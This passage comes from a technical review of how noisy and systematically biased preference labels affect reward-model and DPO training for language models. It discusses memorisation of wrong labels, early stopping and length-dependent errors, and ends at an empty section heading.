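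Separation depends on the model as well as the data. For the safety trait, the distance between the group averages was 3.3 in Llama-3.2-3B, 5.1 in Llama-3.1-8B and 7.2 in the instruction-tuned version of the 8B model. For the trading trait, the distances were 10.3, 18.3 and 19.5. On both traits, noise hurt the instruction-tuned model least and the 3B model most, though extra separation helped little beyond a certain point. Im and Li suggest that developers measure separation before training and use a noise-tolerant loss if it is low. But their evidence comes from choices between very short answers, and writing a good long response may be harder to learn from noisy labels.

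### Effects on the responses a model writes

Gao and colleagues ran an early controlled study of this harder case. They trained T5-Large (770 million parameters) on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a conversation. After SFT, the model wrote eight responses to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. They ranked each pair with their gold reward model and corrupted between 5% and 50% of the rankings. They then trained the model with DPO and measured its win rate against the SFT version. They ran each setting five to ten times.

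They compared three kinds of noise: uniform flips, a vague annotator's errors and an imperfect AI judge's errors. For the vague annotator, they raised the vagueness ω until the labels reached the target noise rate. An ω of 0.9 gave 20% noise on summaries, and 1.06 gave 30% on conversations. An annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly has an ω of 1, and would therefore reverse a little over 20% of the summary pairs and a little under 30% of the conversation pairs even without careless mistakes.

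Below 30% noise, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, with a win rate above 50% on both tasks, but at 50% noise it made the model slightly worse than the SFT version.

In this study, the worst case was a 30-point drop in win rate from 10 points of added noise, and it occurred only at the top of the range, where labels are close to random. People often quote that figure as the study's main finding, but for a dataset with 20% noise, the study implies that another few points would do modest harm. The steep drop occurs where the simple calculation predicts it, since the data requirement quadruples between 40% and 45% noise and becomes infinite at 50%.

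Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of noise at the same rate. This is surprising, because the second and third kinds mostly reverse pairs whose responses are close in quality, where a mistake should matter less, while uniform flips also reverse pairs with a clear winner. The result may be because all the responses came from the same small model, so few pairs differed much in quality. The study may also have had too few runs to detect small differences.

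Stronger regularisation did not limit the damage. Increasing β, which keeps the policy closer to the SFT model, generally didn't help and sometimes lowered the win rate. Higher dropout, which randomly switches off more of the network during training, lowered it significantly. A likely reason is that both methods weaken learning from correct labels as well as wrong ones, when random flips have already made the overall signal too weak.

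Filtering worked better, but only for errors concentrated in close pairs. Gao and colleagues calculated the gold model's confidence that one response was better and dropped pairs below a threshold. A threshold of 0.8, which removed more than half the data, consistently improved results for the second and third kinds of noise. It did nothing for uniform flips, because the filter depends only on the gap between two responses, and uniform flips are equally common at every gap. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and hurt performance in every case. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, since developers have no gold model and must estimate confidence with an imperfect one.

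In other experiments, performance also declined gently at first. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with DPO on 19,852 comparisons and measured its win rates against the same model trained without added flips. *Learning Where It Matters* reports how often Pythia-2.8B, trained with DPO on HH-RLHF, ranked pairs correctly. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a small classifier on 2,818 examples to choose the right option for a message, such as the department that should handle it.

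| Points lost with added random errors | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win rate, Qwen2.5-1.5B (Luo and colleagues) | 4.1 | 8.3 | 15.5 | not tested |
| Accuracy on pairs, Pythia-2.8B (*Learning Where It Matters*) | 1.0 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| Accuracy on hard examples, text matching (*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*) | 2.9 | not tested | 15.9 | not tested |
| Accuracy of a small classifier (Khan and Misri) | 0.2 | 3.4 | not tested | 8.7 |

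The two rows with the smallest losses probably understate the harm noise does in preference training. The Pythia model's accuracy fell only from 63.3% to 57.0%, but HH-RLHF contains many errors to begin with. If a quarter of its test labels are also wrong at random, the true accuracies are about 77% and 64%, and the loss doubles. In a preference pair, every wrong label supports the same wrong answer, whereas Khan and Misri's classifier chose among as many as twelve options, so its wrong labels were spread out. With twelve options and 40% noise, the right option still has 60% of the labels, while each wrong one has less than 4%.

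### Noise in graded preferences

Some datasets record how much better one response is than another. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2 labels, which run from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). Their method learns thresholds that divide reward margins into these seven levels. They tested it by corrupting between 25% and 100% of the labels in two ways and measuring accuracy on the benchmarks RewardBench and RM-Bench.

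| Labels corrupted | RewardBench, moved one level | RewardBench, replaced at random | RM-Bench, replaced at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Moving every label one level up or down had almost no effect. Afsharrad and colleagues attribute this to the learned thresholds, which can compensate for miscalibrated ratings. This kind of noise can turn "slightly better" into a tie, or a tie into "slightly better", but it never reverses a preference. The result therefore shows that the method tolerates imprecise ratings, but gives little information about how it handles reversed preferences.

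Replacing labels at random reverses only some of the preferences they record. A random draw from seven levels has a three in seven chance of favouring the correct response, the same chance of favouring the wrong one, and a one in seven chance of a tie. Replacing 25% of the labels therefore reverses only about 11% of the non-tied pairs. Replaced labels favour neither response on average, so the lead shrinks to 75% of its clean value, as it would if 12.5% of the labels were flipped. Replacing half the labels shrinks the lead as much as flipping 25% of them.

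At 25% replacement, accuracy matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench but fell by 3.9 points on RewardBench, although Afsharrad and colleagues describe performance at this rate as matching the baseline. Some of this drop could be chance, since the scores for shifted labels also vary by several points in no consistent order. The decline at higher rates is too large and regular to be chance.

With half the labels replaced, accuracy also fell less on RewardBench's safety questions (from 89.7% to 87.8%) than on its difficult chat questions (from 72.8% to 63.6%). This fits Im and Li's account if the model can separate safe from unsafe answers more easily than it can separate two plausible chat replies. However, the safety trait in their own work was the poorly separated one, so safety questions are not always easier.

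### Whether scale makes random errors unimportant

More data can compensate for random errors, but the return on more data is small with or without noise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study how much a policy can gain from a reward model trained on M comparisons. If true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, they prove that:

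gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2qM)})

K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence allowed between the policy and the reference model, and q is the share of labelled responses relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons help pick out the best of a limited set of responses, and the best of n random draws from a normal distribution improves only as √(2 log n). The same upper bound applies whether labels are clean or sampled from the Bradley-Terry model, but noise affects how closely a given amount of data can approach it.

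Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs, used each one to choose the best of up to 8,192 responses, and recorded the highest resulting gold score. In the noisy version, Bradley-Terry sampling changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The gains still grew roughly as √log M, but the fit was looser. R² (the share of variation that the curve explains) fell from 0.992 to 0.951 for the 0.6-billion-parameter reward model and from 0.989 to 0.963 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. They suggest that noisy labels need more comparisons before the errors average out.

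Getting a third of the labels wrong could still do harm despite this result, because R² describes the shape of the curve, and two curves of the same shape can have different heights. The errors were also mild, because Bradley-Terry sampling mostly reverses pairs with similar scores.

The slow growth suggests why large datasets tolerate noise. At 40% noise, 300,000 labels are about as useful as 12,000 clean ones. If the gain followed a pure √log M curve, this noise would reduce the achievable gain by about 14%, compared with about 30% for a dataset of 600 labels. These percentages are only a rough guide because the fitted curves don't start at zero.

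A large dataset offers less protection against random errors on rare topics. Suppose a dataset of a million pairs contains 50 in which the user asks for someone's private address. At 20% noise those 50 pairs are as informative as 18 clean ones, and at 40% noise, as two. The rest of the dataset helps only if the model generalises from other refusals. Random errors can therefore have little effect on average quality and still leave the model's behaviour on an uncommon safety question largely to chance.

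The evidence on model size is mixed. In Im and Li's tests, the 8B model tolerated noise better than the 3B model, but that compares only two versions of Llama. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) found that wrong labels hurt smaller models more on two kinds of task and larger models more on question answering. A larger model may separate good answers from bad ones more clearly, which would help it average out flipped labels, but it also has more capacity to memorise them. None of these experiments trained a policy with more than 8 billion parameters, so they can't show which effect is stronger in the largest current models.

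## Memorising wrong labels while learning the general rule

The averaging argument depends on a model treating similar examples alike, so that the correct labels among them outweigh the wrong ones. But a large network can also follow the general rule on most inputs and make an exception for each mislabelled training example, reproducing its wrong label and so reaching 100% training accuracy. How much these exceptions harm accuracy on new cases depends on how far each one spreads to similar inputs.

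### From random labels to rare examples

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that image networks can memorise random labels. They gave a random label to every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network with 1.6 million parameters fitted all of these labels but scored 9.8% on the test images, no better than chance. The same network scored about 86% after training on the true labels. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, another network fitted 95% of a million random labels. A lack of capacity to memorise therefore can't explain why networks generalise well from real data.

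With only some labels randomised, the networks again fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. Randomising labels also removes correct ones, so this rise alone doesn't show that memorising does harm. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) provides evidence of harm by tracking accuracy during training. With between 20% and 80% of the labels randomised, accuracy on clean validation images peaked before the network had fitted its whole training set, then fell as it fitted the rest. The network first learned the simple patterns that many images share, and memorised the exceptions later.

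They also found that dropout slowed the memorisation of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real ones. Gao and colleagues did not see this benefit in their DPO experiments.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave memorisation a formal definition. For a training example with input x and label y:

mem = P(model trained on all the data predicts y for x) − P(model trained without this example predicts y for x)

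A value near 1 means that the model gets the label right only because it saw it. Feldman argues that accurate models need to memorise labels in this way. Data contain many small subgroups, some represented by a single training example whose label the model can't infer from the others. Some of these subgroups are common enough to appear again in new cases, but the model can't tell which ones from a single example, so its best strategy is to memorise all such examples. In Feldman's numerical illustration, with 50,000 examples spread very unevenly over 50,000 types, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their type, and a learner that fails to fit them loses about seven percentage points of accuracy.

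How the argument applies to a wrong label depends on what else is in the dataset. If hundreds of other pairs favour refusing to give out a private address, the model can learn the right answer from them, and memorising the one reversed pair is unnecessary and possibly harmful. But if the reversed pair is the only one of its kind, no other example contradicts it, and fitting it is still the best policy on average, provided that labels on such isolated examples are more often right than wrong. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) supports this account with experiments showing that image networks memorise outliers and mislabelled images, but also examples that substantially improve accuracy on similar-looking test images.

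### How a transformer stores a wrong sum

These studies provide little evidence about what happens inside a network when it memorises a wrong label. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) examined this in small transformers, the type of network behind language models. They trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, 2,000 of which had wrong answers. Each wrong answer differed from the correct one in every digit, so partly correct addition could not produce it.

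They then checked whether the first digit of the model's answer to each of the 2,000 corrupted sums matched the wrong answer in the training data or the correct answer, which the model never saw. When they supplied the correct first digit, the model completed the correct answer almost perfectly, even for sums whose wrong answers it had memorised.

By step 4,000, the model gave the correct first digit on nearly all the corrupted sums, although training had penalised it for this every time. After step 5,000, these correct answers became rarer and the memorised wrong ones replaced them. When training ended at step 12,000, the model reproduced almost all the wrong answers and also solved almost all of 10,000 new sums. Each step used 2,048 examples, so the model had processed each wrong sum about 250 times before it began to memorise them.

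Du and colleagues tested whether the model still worked out the correct answer on memorised sums by using the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an earlier layer's activations. Just before the last layer, this gave the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorised digit about 10% of the time. After the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. The last layer therefore overwrites a correct answer that the earlier layers have at least partly computed. They may not have computed it fully, since adding the two leading digits and ignoring any carry also gives the correct digit about half the time.

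The second task tested this further, with questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To reason its way to the answer, a model has to identify first the mentor, Drew, and then Drew's crush, Helen. Du and colleagues again corrupted 5% of the training answers. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden activations. In one middle layer, the probe recovered the correct name for more than 30% of the memorised questions, compared with 5% by chance.

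A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Du and colleagues removed the directions in the activations that encode the intermediate person. This made the memorised wrong answers substantially less likely, though the effect was smaller than on correct answers to new questions. The memorised exceptions therefore relied on the same reasoning that the model used for everything else, although it could in principle have linked each question directly to the wrong name.

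For the sums, the researchers traced the exceptions to individual neurons. One neuron was active when a sum lay between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. The training data contained the false equation 3536 + 4028 = 6108 (the correct answer is 7564). After memorisation, the neuron's activity on this sum was 0.18 instead of 2.07, while its general pattern was largely unchanged. When they replaced the later layers' neuron activations with those from step 1,000, before memorisation, the model mostly stopped giving the wrong answers and still solved new sums. The memorised errors did so little damage because each one was a small local change to a neuron that otherwise worked as before.

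Du and colleagues found similar results with 2% and 10% of the answers corrupted, and in a 500-million-parameter Qwen model that they trained from scratch on the sums. They expect generalisation to break down if the noise rate is high enough.

### When the wrong labels come first

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found almost the opposite order. They trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7, using half of the 12,769 possible pairs. At the start of training, accuracy rose faster on the wrong labels than on the correct ones. The larger networks soon fitted both kinds of label completely, but their accuracy on unseen pairs improved only much later, a delay called grokking.

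| | Du and colleagues | Liu and Lu |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Four-digit sums, written digit by digit | Addition modulo 113, one symbol per number |
| Network | Four-layer transformer | Two-layer network |
| Wrong labels | 2 to 10% | Up to 80% |
| Examples per update | 2,048 of 40,000 | All of them (about 6,400) |
| Length of training | About 600 epochs | 200,000 epochs |
| Order of learning | The rule, then the wrong labels | Wrong labels slightly ahead of correct ones, the rule much later |

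Liu and Lu attribute the early lead of the wrong labels to the size of the updates. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and in their experiments each epoch was a single update computed from every example at once. If g₁ is the summed gradient of the correctly labelled examples and g₂ that of the N₂ mislabelled ones, an update reduces the average loss on a mislabelled example at a rate proportional to:

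g₂ · (g₁ + g₂) / N₂

The rate for correct labels is the same except that g₁ replaces the first g₂ and the divisor is N₁, the number of correct labels. At the start of training, the two gradients partly oppose each other, but both rates are positive. When few labels are wrong, dividing by the small N₂ can make the rate for wrong labels larger than the rate for correct ones. With small batches, each update uses different wrong labels, and an update that helps the network fit some of them rarely helps it fit the others. Liu and Lu therefore expect the wrong labels' lead to shrink or disappear, which is consistent with Du and colleagues' result.

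They report the same early lead on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but that evidence is weak. With 5% of the labels wrong, accuracy after one epoch was 10.9% on the wrong labels and 2.9% on the correct ones. A network that had memorised nothing would produce nearly the same numbers. If it classifies only 2.9% of digits correctly, it gives one of the nine wrong answers for the other 97.1%. A ninth of those answers would match a randomly chosen wrong label by chance, which is 10.8% of all digits. Modular addition has 112 wrong answers instead of nine, so chance matches are too rare to explain the lead there.

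Batch size doesn't explain why the rule itself came so late. The way the two tasks present numbers is a more likely reason. In the modular task every number is a separate symbol, so the network has no indication that 57 and 58 are neighbours, and partial solutions probably help little. Four-digit sums all use the same ten digits, and even a crude rule about the leading digits is often right. Du and colleagues themselves cite grokking as a counterexample to the idea that generalisation always comes first.

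Although the order differed, both studies found the correct rule inside networks that had memorised wrong labels. In the modular task, each neuron's weights approximate a wave across the 113 numbers. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron. A network trained with 80% wrong labels answered unseen pairs poorly, but the filtered version answered almost all of them correctly. A similar filter on a transformer raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8% and cut the share of wrong labels it reproduced from 100% to 36.8%. Removing whole neurons helped much less, because the rule and the exceptions were spread over many of the same neurons. The filter requires knowing the solution's mathematical form in advance, which nobody does for preferences.

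Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) found something similar in image networks that had memorised shuffled labels, in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. A simple classifier that used a hidden layer's activations was in some cases more than twice as accurate on test images as the network's own output. But they fitted this classifier to the training data, so some of its advantage may come from the classifier averaging out the wrong labels.

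### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, applied Feldman's definition to preference data. Their measure, counterfactual memorisation (CM), is the difference between two averages for each pair:

CM = average P(chosen beats rejected) in models that trained on the pair − the same average in models that did not

Suppose reward models trained on the reversed address pair give the disclosure a 90% chance of winning on average, and models that never saw the pair give it 30%. The pair's CM is 0.6. If both groups give it 90%, the CM is zero, because the models have learned from other pairs to prefer the disclosure.

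Verhoeven and colleagues estimated CM on two datasets, PRISM, with 57,900 pairs and responses from 21 language models, and the English part of Community Alignment, with 137,000 pairs and responses from a single model. For each dataset, they trained 25 copies of a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B, each on a different subset of the data. Every pair was in 20 of the subsets and absent from the other five. They kept all of a user's pairs together so that a model could not learn about an absent pair from that user's other choices. They then fitted a regression to see which features of a pair predicted its CM.

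In both datasets, memorisation increased with the user's margin, which is how strongly the user preferred the chosen response. Models trained on a pair predicted it better when the margin was larger, while models that had not seen the pair did little better except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation because an ideal reward model would learn a general rule for the obvious cases and memorise only the difficult ones. But a pair that is easy for the user may not be easy for the models, which predicted most unseen high-margin pairs only about as well as other unseen pairs. In PRISM, the training loss included the user's margin, which may also explain part of the effect. Community Alignment does not record how strongly users preferred a response, so the researchers estimated margins from different users' choices on the same prompts.

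In PRISM, the strongest predictor of CM was which language models had written the two responses. Reward models learned to favour the style of particular models, broadly the ones users liked, and had to memorise pairs in which a response from an unpopular model won. Favouring those styles improves accuracy on PRISM but does little to help a reward model judge the quality of responses from other models.

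Length and compliance had a similar effect. On unseen pairs, the reward models tended to favour the longer, more complex response and the one that did what the user asked. They generalised easily to pairs that fitted this pattern, but had to memorise many of the pairs in which the chosen response was a short answer or a refusal. In PRISM, the pairs with the highest CM often had very brief chosen responses, some only one word long.

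These associations do not prove causation, and the regression explained only 39% of the variation in CM in PRISM and about a third in Community Alignment. Individual CM values are also noisy, because there were only five models to estimate how well each pair could be predicted without training on it. A smaller run with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

### Why toy results carry over only partly

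In the arithmetic experiments, the labels that a model had to memorise as exceptions were the wrong ones. Preference data has no exact rule to separate errors from legitimate exceptions, and Verhoeven and colleagues did not know which of their labels were wrong. A high CM shows only that a model trained on the rest of the data would not predict the label. In the address pair, the correct choice is short and refuses the request, which is the kind of label that their reward models had to memorise. The reversed label favours the long, compliant response, so a reward model might predict it without training on it. The correct label could therefore have a higher CM than the wrong one.

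The noise also differs from that in preference data in amount and type. Du and colleagues corrupted at most 10% of their labels, well below the estimated error rates for preference data. Liu and Lu corrupted up to 80%, but they spread the errors over 112 wrong answers, so each wrong answer received less than 1% of the labels while the correct answer kept 20%. A preference pair has only one possible wrong label, so flipping 80% of the labels would reverse what the model learns.

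Other differences make harmful memorisation less likely in preference training. Reward models start from a pretrained language model and usually pass through the data only a few times, not hundreds. Afsharrad and colleagues' reward models still followed the general preference after five epochs of training on very noisy data. None of these studies tested whether a reward model that has memorised a reversed pair still computes the correct preference internally, as Du and colleagues' transformer did with its sums.

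### Why early stopping helps, and when it fails

The Bradley-Terry loss shows why memorisation tends to come late in preference training. Suppose the better response is obvious in every pair and 20% of the pairs are reversed at random. The best margin for a general rule is then 1.39, the limit calculated earlier, which gives an average loss of about 0.50. Strengthening the rule beyond that can't reduce the loss, so the model can only lower it by treating individual pairs as exceptions. Early stopping means ending training around the time this begins.

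*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (2019) proves, for large networks under simplifying assumptions, that early in training the weights stay close to their starting values and the network fits only the correct labels. In the CIFAR-10 experiments in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025), the network also learned the true classes before it memorised the wrong labels. Its accuracy on the mislabelled training images, measured against those labels, first fell and then rose to 100%. Reinforcement learning can follow a similar course. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the performance of a model trained entirely on noise peaked at about step 200 of 600 and then got worse.

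For reward models, early stopping usually means training for only one or two epochs. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) analyses the extreme case of a single update in a simplified setting where every response has its own adjustable score. If all scores start out equal, the difference between two responses after one update is:

score(A) − score(B) = α · [(wins of A − losses of A) − (wins of B − losses of B)]

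where α is the size of the update. A response that won its only comparison because of a labelling mistake gets a score of α, while one with 80 wins and 20 losses gets 60α. If training continued until the loss stopped falling, the first response's score would grow without limit, because it has never lost. Stopping early therefore limits the influence of any single label.

Extra epochs do harm much sooner in some studies than in others. Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models were most accurate on held-out pairs after one epoch, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment. After three epochs, which the researchers chose to study memorisation, accuracy had fallen to 63% and 69%. *Command A* (2025), from the AI company Cohere, reports a catastrophic collapse on a second epoch, whereas in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) accuracy had not fallen significantly after five epochs. One epoch is a sensible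 default, but developers still need to check accuracy on held-out data.

That check works even if some of the held-out labels are wrong, as long as the errors are random. Random errors pull the measured accuracy towards 50%, but it still peaks at the same point in training, apart from sampling noise. If the held-out labels share a systematic error with the training labels, measured accuracy will keep rising while the model learns the error. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) avoids held-out labels by tracking how the model's predictions change during training. This method doesn't work when the labels are nearly clean, but early stopping may not be needed then.

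A single stopping point may also not suit the whole network. *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2021) found that the later layers of image networks are much more sensitive to wrong labels than the earlier ones. By the time the earlier layers have learned enough, the later ones may already be memorising wrong labels. Bai and colleagues therefore train the earlier layers for more epochs than the later ones, and report better and more stable results than with ordinary early stopping.

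Stopping early can be a mistake, because test error sometimes falls, rises while the network memorises noise, and then falls again, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. *Instance-dependent Early Stopping* (2025) found that when this happened in experiments on CIFAR-100 with 10% wrong labels, longer training gave better results than conventional early stopping. Grokking is an extreme case. Liu and Lu's networks would not have learned the rule if training had stopped as soon as they fitted the training data.

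Early stopping also keeps a model from learning correct labels that it would have to memorise. If Feldman is right, these include many examples that are the only one of their kind, and Verhoeven and colleagues' results suggest that in preference data they include refusals and other short answers. A reward model trained for only one epoch might be little affected by randomly reversed pairs but still fail to learn when a refusal is the better response. Early stopping doesn't protect against errors that follow a simple pattern, either. If annotators often choose the longer response just because it is longer, the model can learn that preference in the first epoch, along with the correct rules.

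## Errors that follow a pattern

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 preference pairs. The better response is the longer one in half of them and the shorter one in the other half. An annotator gets 200 labels wrong. If the errors are random, about 100 fall in each half, and the rule "shorter is better" matches the label in about 500 pairs (400 correct labels and 100 reversed ones). This is no better than chance, so a model gains nothing by learning the rule. But if all 200 errors fall on pairs whose better response is longer, the rule matches the label in 700 pairs. The noise rate is still 20%, but the model can now lower its loss by learning that shorter is better.

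Judging by quality alone would match 800 labels, so the model learns both rules. Take a simple reward model whose margin in favour of the better response is a + b when that response is shorter and a − b when it is longer. To allow for close calls, suppose annotators without the length problem would choose the better response 90% of the time. With unlimited data, the fitted margins are:

a + b = log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 and a − b = log(0.58/0.42) = 0.32

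The 0.58 comes from the 40% noise rate among pairs whose better response is longer. Solving gives a weight on quality of a = 1.26 and a weight on brevity of b = 0.94, so the model favours the shorter of two equally good responses 72% of the time. If the errors were random, both margins would be 1.05 and b would be zero. Collecting more labels from the same annotator doesn't reduce b. With 10,000 pairs, the false rule that shorter responses are better matches about 7,000 labels, and the larger sample makes the estimate of b more precise.

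The effect of patterned errors depends on the noise rate within a group of pairs that the model can recognise. If the annotator had made 300 errors on the 500 pairs whose better response is longer, most labels in that group would be wrong, and the model would learn to prefer the worse response in such pairs. This reversal would begin once errors in the group passed 250, or 25% of all 1,000 labels, whereas random errors would have to pass 50% of all labels. For a group that makes up 2% of the dataset, errors in just over 1% of all labels would be enough if they all fell in that group.

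Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same reasoning to annotators' states of mind, a hypothesis they have not yet tested. If stress affects each annotator differently, its effects average out like other random errors, but if working conditions push annotators towards, say, emotionally intense replies for months, collecting more labels won't remove the shift. Checks on agreement between annotators won't reveal this shared bias either.

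### Length-dependent flips in preference data

*Learning Where It Matters* compares random errors with patterned ones by flipping HH-RLHF labels either at random or, to make shorter responses appear better, on pairs selected by length. It trains Pythia-2.8B with plain DPO, with a noise-robust variant called Dr.DPO, and with the paper's own method, GAPO, which gives less weight to pairs whose margin drops sharply after a small change to the model's weights.

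| Accuracy on test pairs | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, random flips | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| DPO, length-dependent flips | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| Dr.DPO, random flips | 66.2% | 65.4% | 64.2% | 62.7% | 58.8% |
| Dr.DPO, length-dependent flips | 66.2% | 62.1% | 49.2% | 48.3% | 44.9% |
| GAPO, length-dependent flips | 66.8% | 63.3% | 58.3% | 56.6% | 52.0% |

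Flipping 10% of the labels lowered DPO's score by one point when the flips were random and by almost 12 points when they depended on length. DPO's scores don't fall steadily as the flip rate rises, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance. Dr.DPO beat plain DPO at every rate of random flips. With length-dependent flips, however, it fell below plain DPO, and below 50%, once the rate reached 20%. GAPO did better than Dr.DPO on length-dependent flips, though at 40% it only equalled plain DPO.

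*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) suggests why Dr.DPO failed. The method gives more weight to pairs that the model already ranks in line with their labels. When errors are random, most of those labels are correct. But once a model has learned that shorter is better, the wrong labels become easy to fit, and correct labels that favour a longer response look like mistakes.

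A model can score near 50% accuracy by following a consistent rule rather than guessing. If the better response is the shorter one in half of a test set's pairs, a model that always prefers the shorter response gets that half right and the other half wrong. If the better response is longer in slightly more than half of the pairs, the model scores below 50%, which may explain Dr.DPO's 44.9%. A developer who suspects a length bias therefore needs to measure accuracy separately on pairs where the better response is shorter and pairs where it is longer.

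*When Human Preferences Flip* shows more clearly that a model can learn the pattern of errors itself. Its experiments use HH_Golden, a version of the Anthropic data with a much wider gap between chosen and rejected responses. The experimenters scored each pair with a formula based on features such as response length, then flipped the label of every pair whose score passed a cutoff. Pythia-1B, trained with DPO, ranked 98.9% of clean test pairs correctly when no labels were flipped, and 93.5%, 83.5%, 73.3% and 58.6% as the flip rate rose from 10% to 40%. Accuracy fell by roughly as many percentage points as the flip rate rose. This would happen if the model had learned which kinds of pair had flipped labels and then reversed its preferences on new pairs of those kinds.

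A correction that assumes the same error rate for every pair helped at error rates of 10% and 20%, but did slightly worse than plain DPO at 40%. Another method, which estimated each pair's error rate from the lengths of its responses, kept accuracy at 98.8%. However, the experimenters knew which features to give this method, and developers normally don't.

Flipped labels did not always harm a model's ranking accuracy and its writing to the same degree. On HH_Golden, flipping 10% of the labels cut DPO's win rate against the SFT model from 87% to 34%, although accuracy was still above 93%. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labelled comparisons, flipping 40% reduced accuracy from 68% to 52% but the win rate only from 67% to 64%.

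### Patterned errors in simulated robots

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested a wider range of patterns, but on simulated robots instead of language models. A program compares short clips of a robot's movement, a reward model learns from these comparisons, and the robot learns to walk or run by maximising the predicted reward. The training algorithm, RIME, filters out or reverses labels that strongly contradict the reward model. The table gives the average return, a measure of how well the robot performs the task, when 30% of the labels are wrong.

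| Pairs that receive wrong labels | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any pair, at random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Clips with similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Clips with very different joint forces | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Clips that the reward model scores almost equally | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similar movements and almost equal scores | 369 | 295 | 156 |
| Different joint forces and almost equal scores | 338 | 403 | 130 |

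Each figure averages five runs, with standard deviations often above 100, so only the larger differences are informative. On HalfCheetah and Quadruped, every patterned error did more harm than random error. On Walker, the three simple patterns did less harm than random error, and the two combinations did about as much. At a 10% error rate, patterned errors were worse than random ones in 83% of cases across the three robots. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME can sometimes spot errors more easily when they are confined to clips with unusual joint forces, because they all occur in one recognisable kind of pair.

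They also report that algorithms without any noise filter can outperform RIME in most settings, but only their HalfCheetah result suggests that the filter was a disadvantage. They compared RIME with three such algorithms. If all four were equally good, RIME would fail to come first 75% of the time. It failed to come first in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped.

### Which patterns do harm

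Gao and colleagues found that the type of noise hardly matters, which seems to contradict these results, but none of their three noise types depended on a surface feature such as length. Every pair, however close, was also more likely to be labelled correctly than incorrectly. No recognisable group of pairs therefore had mostly wrong labels, and no false rule could help the model predict the labels. Their simulated AI judge made an independent error on each response, whereas a real judge that overrates long answers repeats the same mistake across them. Their result shows that the noise rate matters more than the type only among errors without such a pattern.

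Like the vague annotator that Gao and colleagues simulated, Li and colleagues mislabeled pairs of clips with almost equal scores. The vague annotator gets close pairs wrong up to half the time, but Li and colleagues reversed every pair whose scores differed by less than a cutoff. They chose these pairs using the reward model's current scores, so the errors kept moving to the pairs the model was least certain about.

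Some patterned errors do less harm than random ones. Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model to judge pairs of images from a task of balancing a pole on a cart. The model mislabelled 45.8% of the pairs, but the resulting policy had a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for a policy trained with random errors at the same rate. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of nearly identical images, where choosing the wrong one does little harm.

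An error can also be perfectly consistent without harming preference learning. An annotator who rates every response two points too high reverses no preferences, and Afsharrad and colleagues found little damage from shifting graded preferences by one level. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) reports that shifting ratings by up to two points hurt its model more than adding random variation did. But that model predicts the ratings themselves, so a constant shift makes its predictions wrong even if the order of the responses stays the same. Rating errors can harm preference training when a feature raises the rating of only one response in a pair.

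### How a small bias grows

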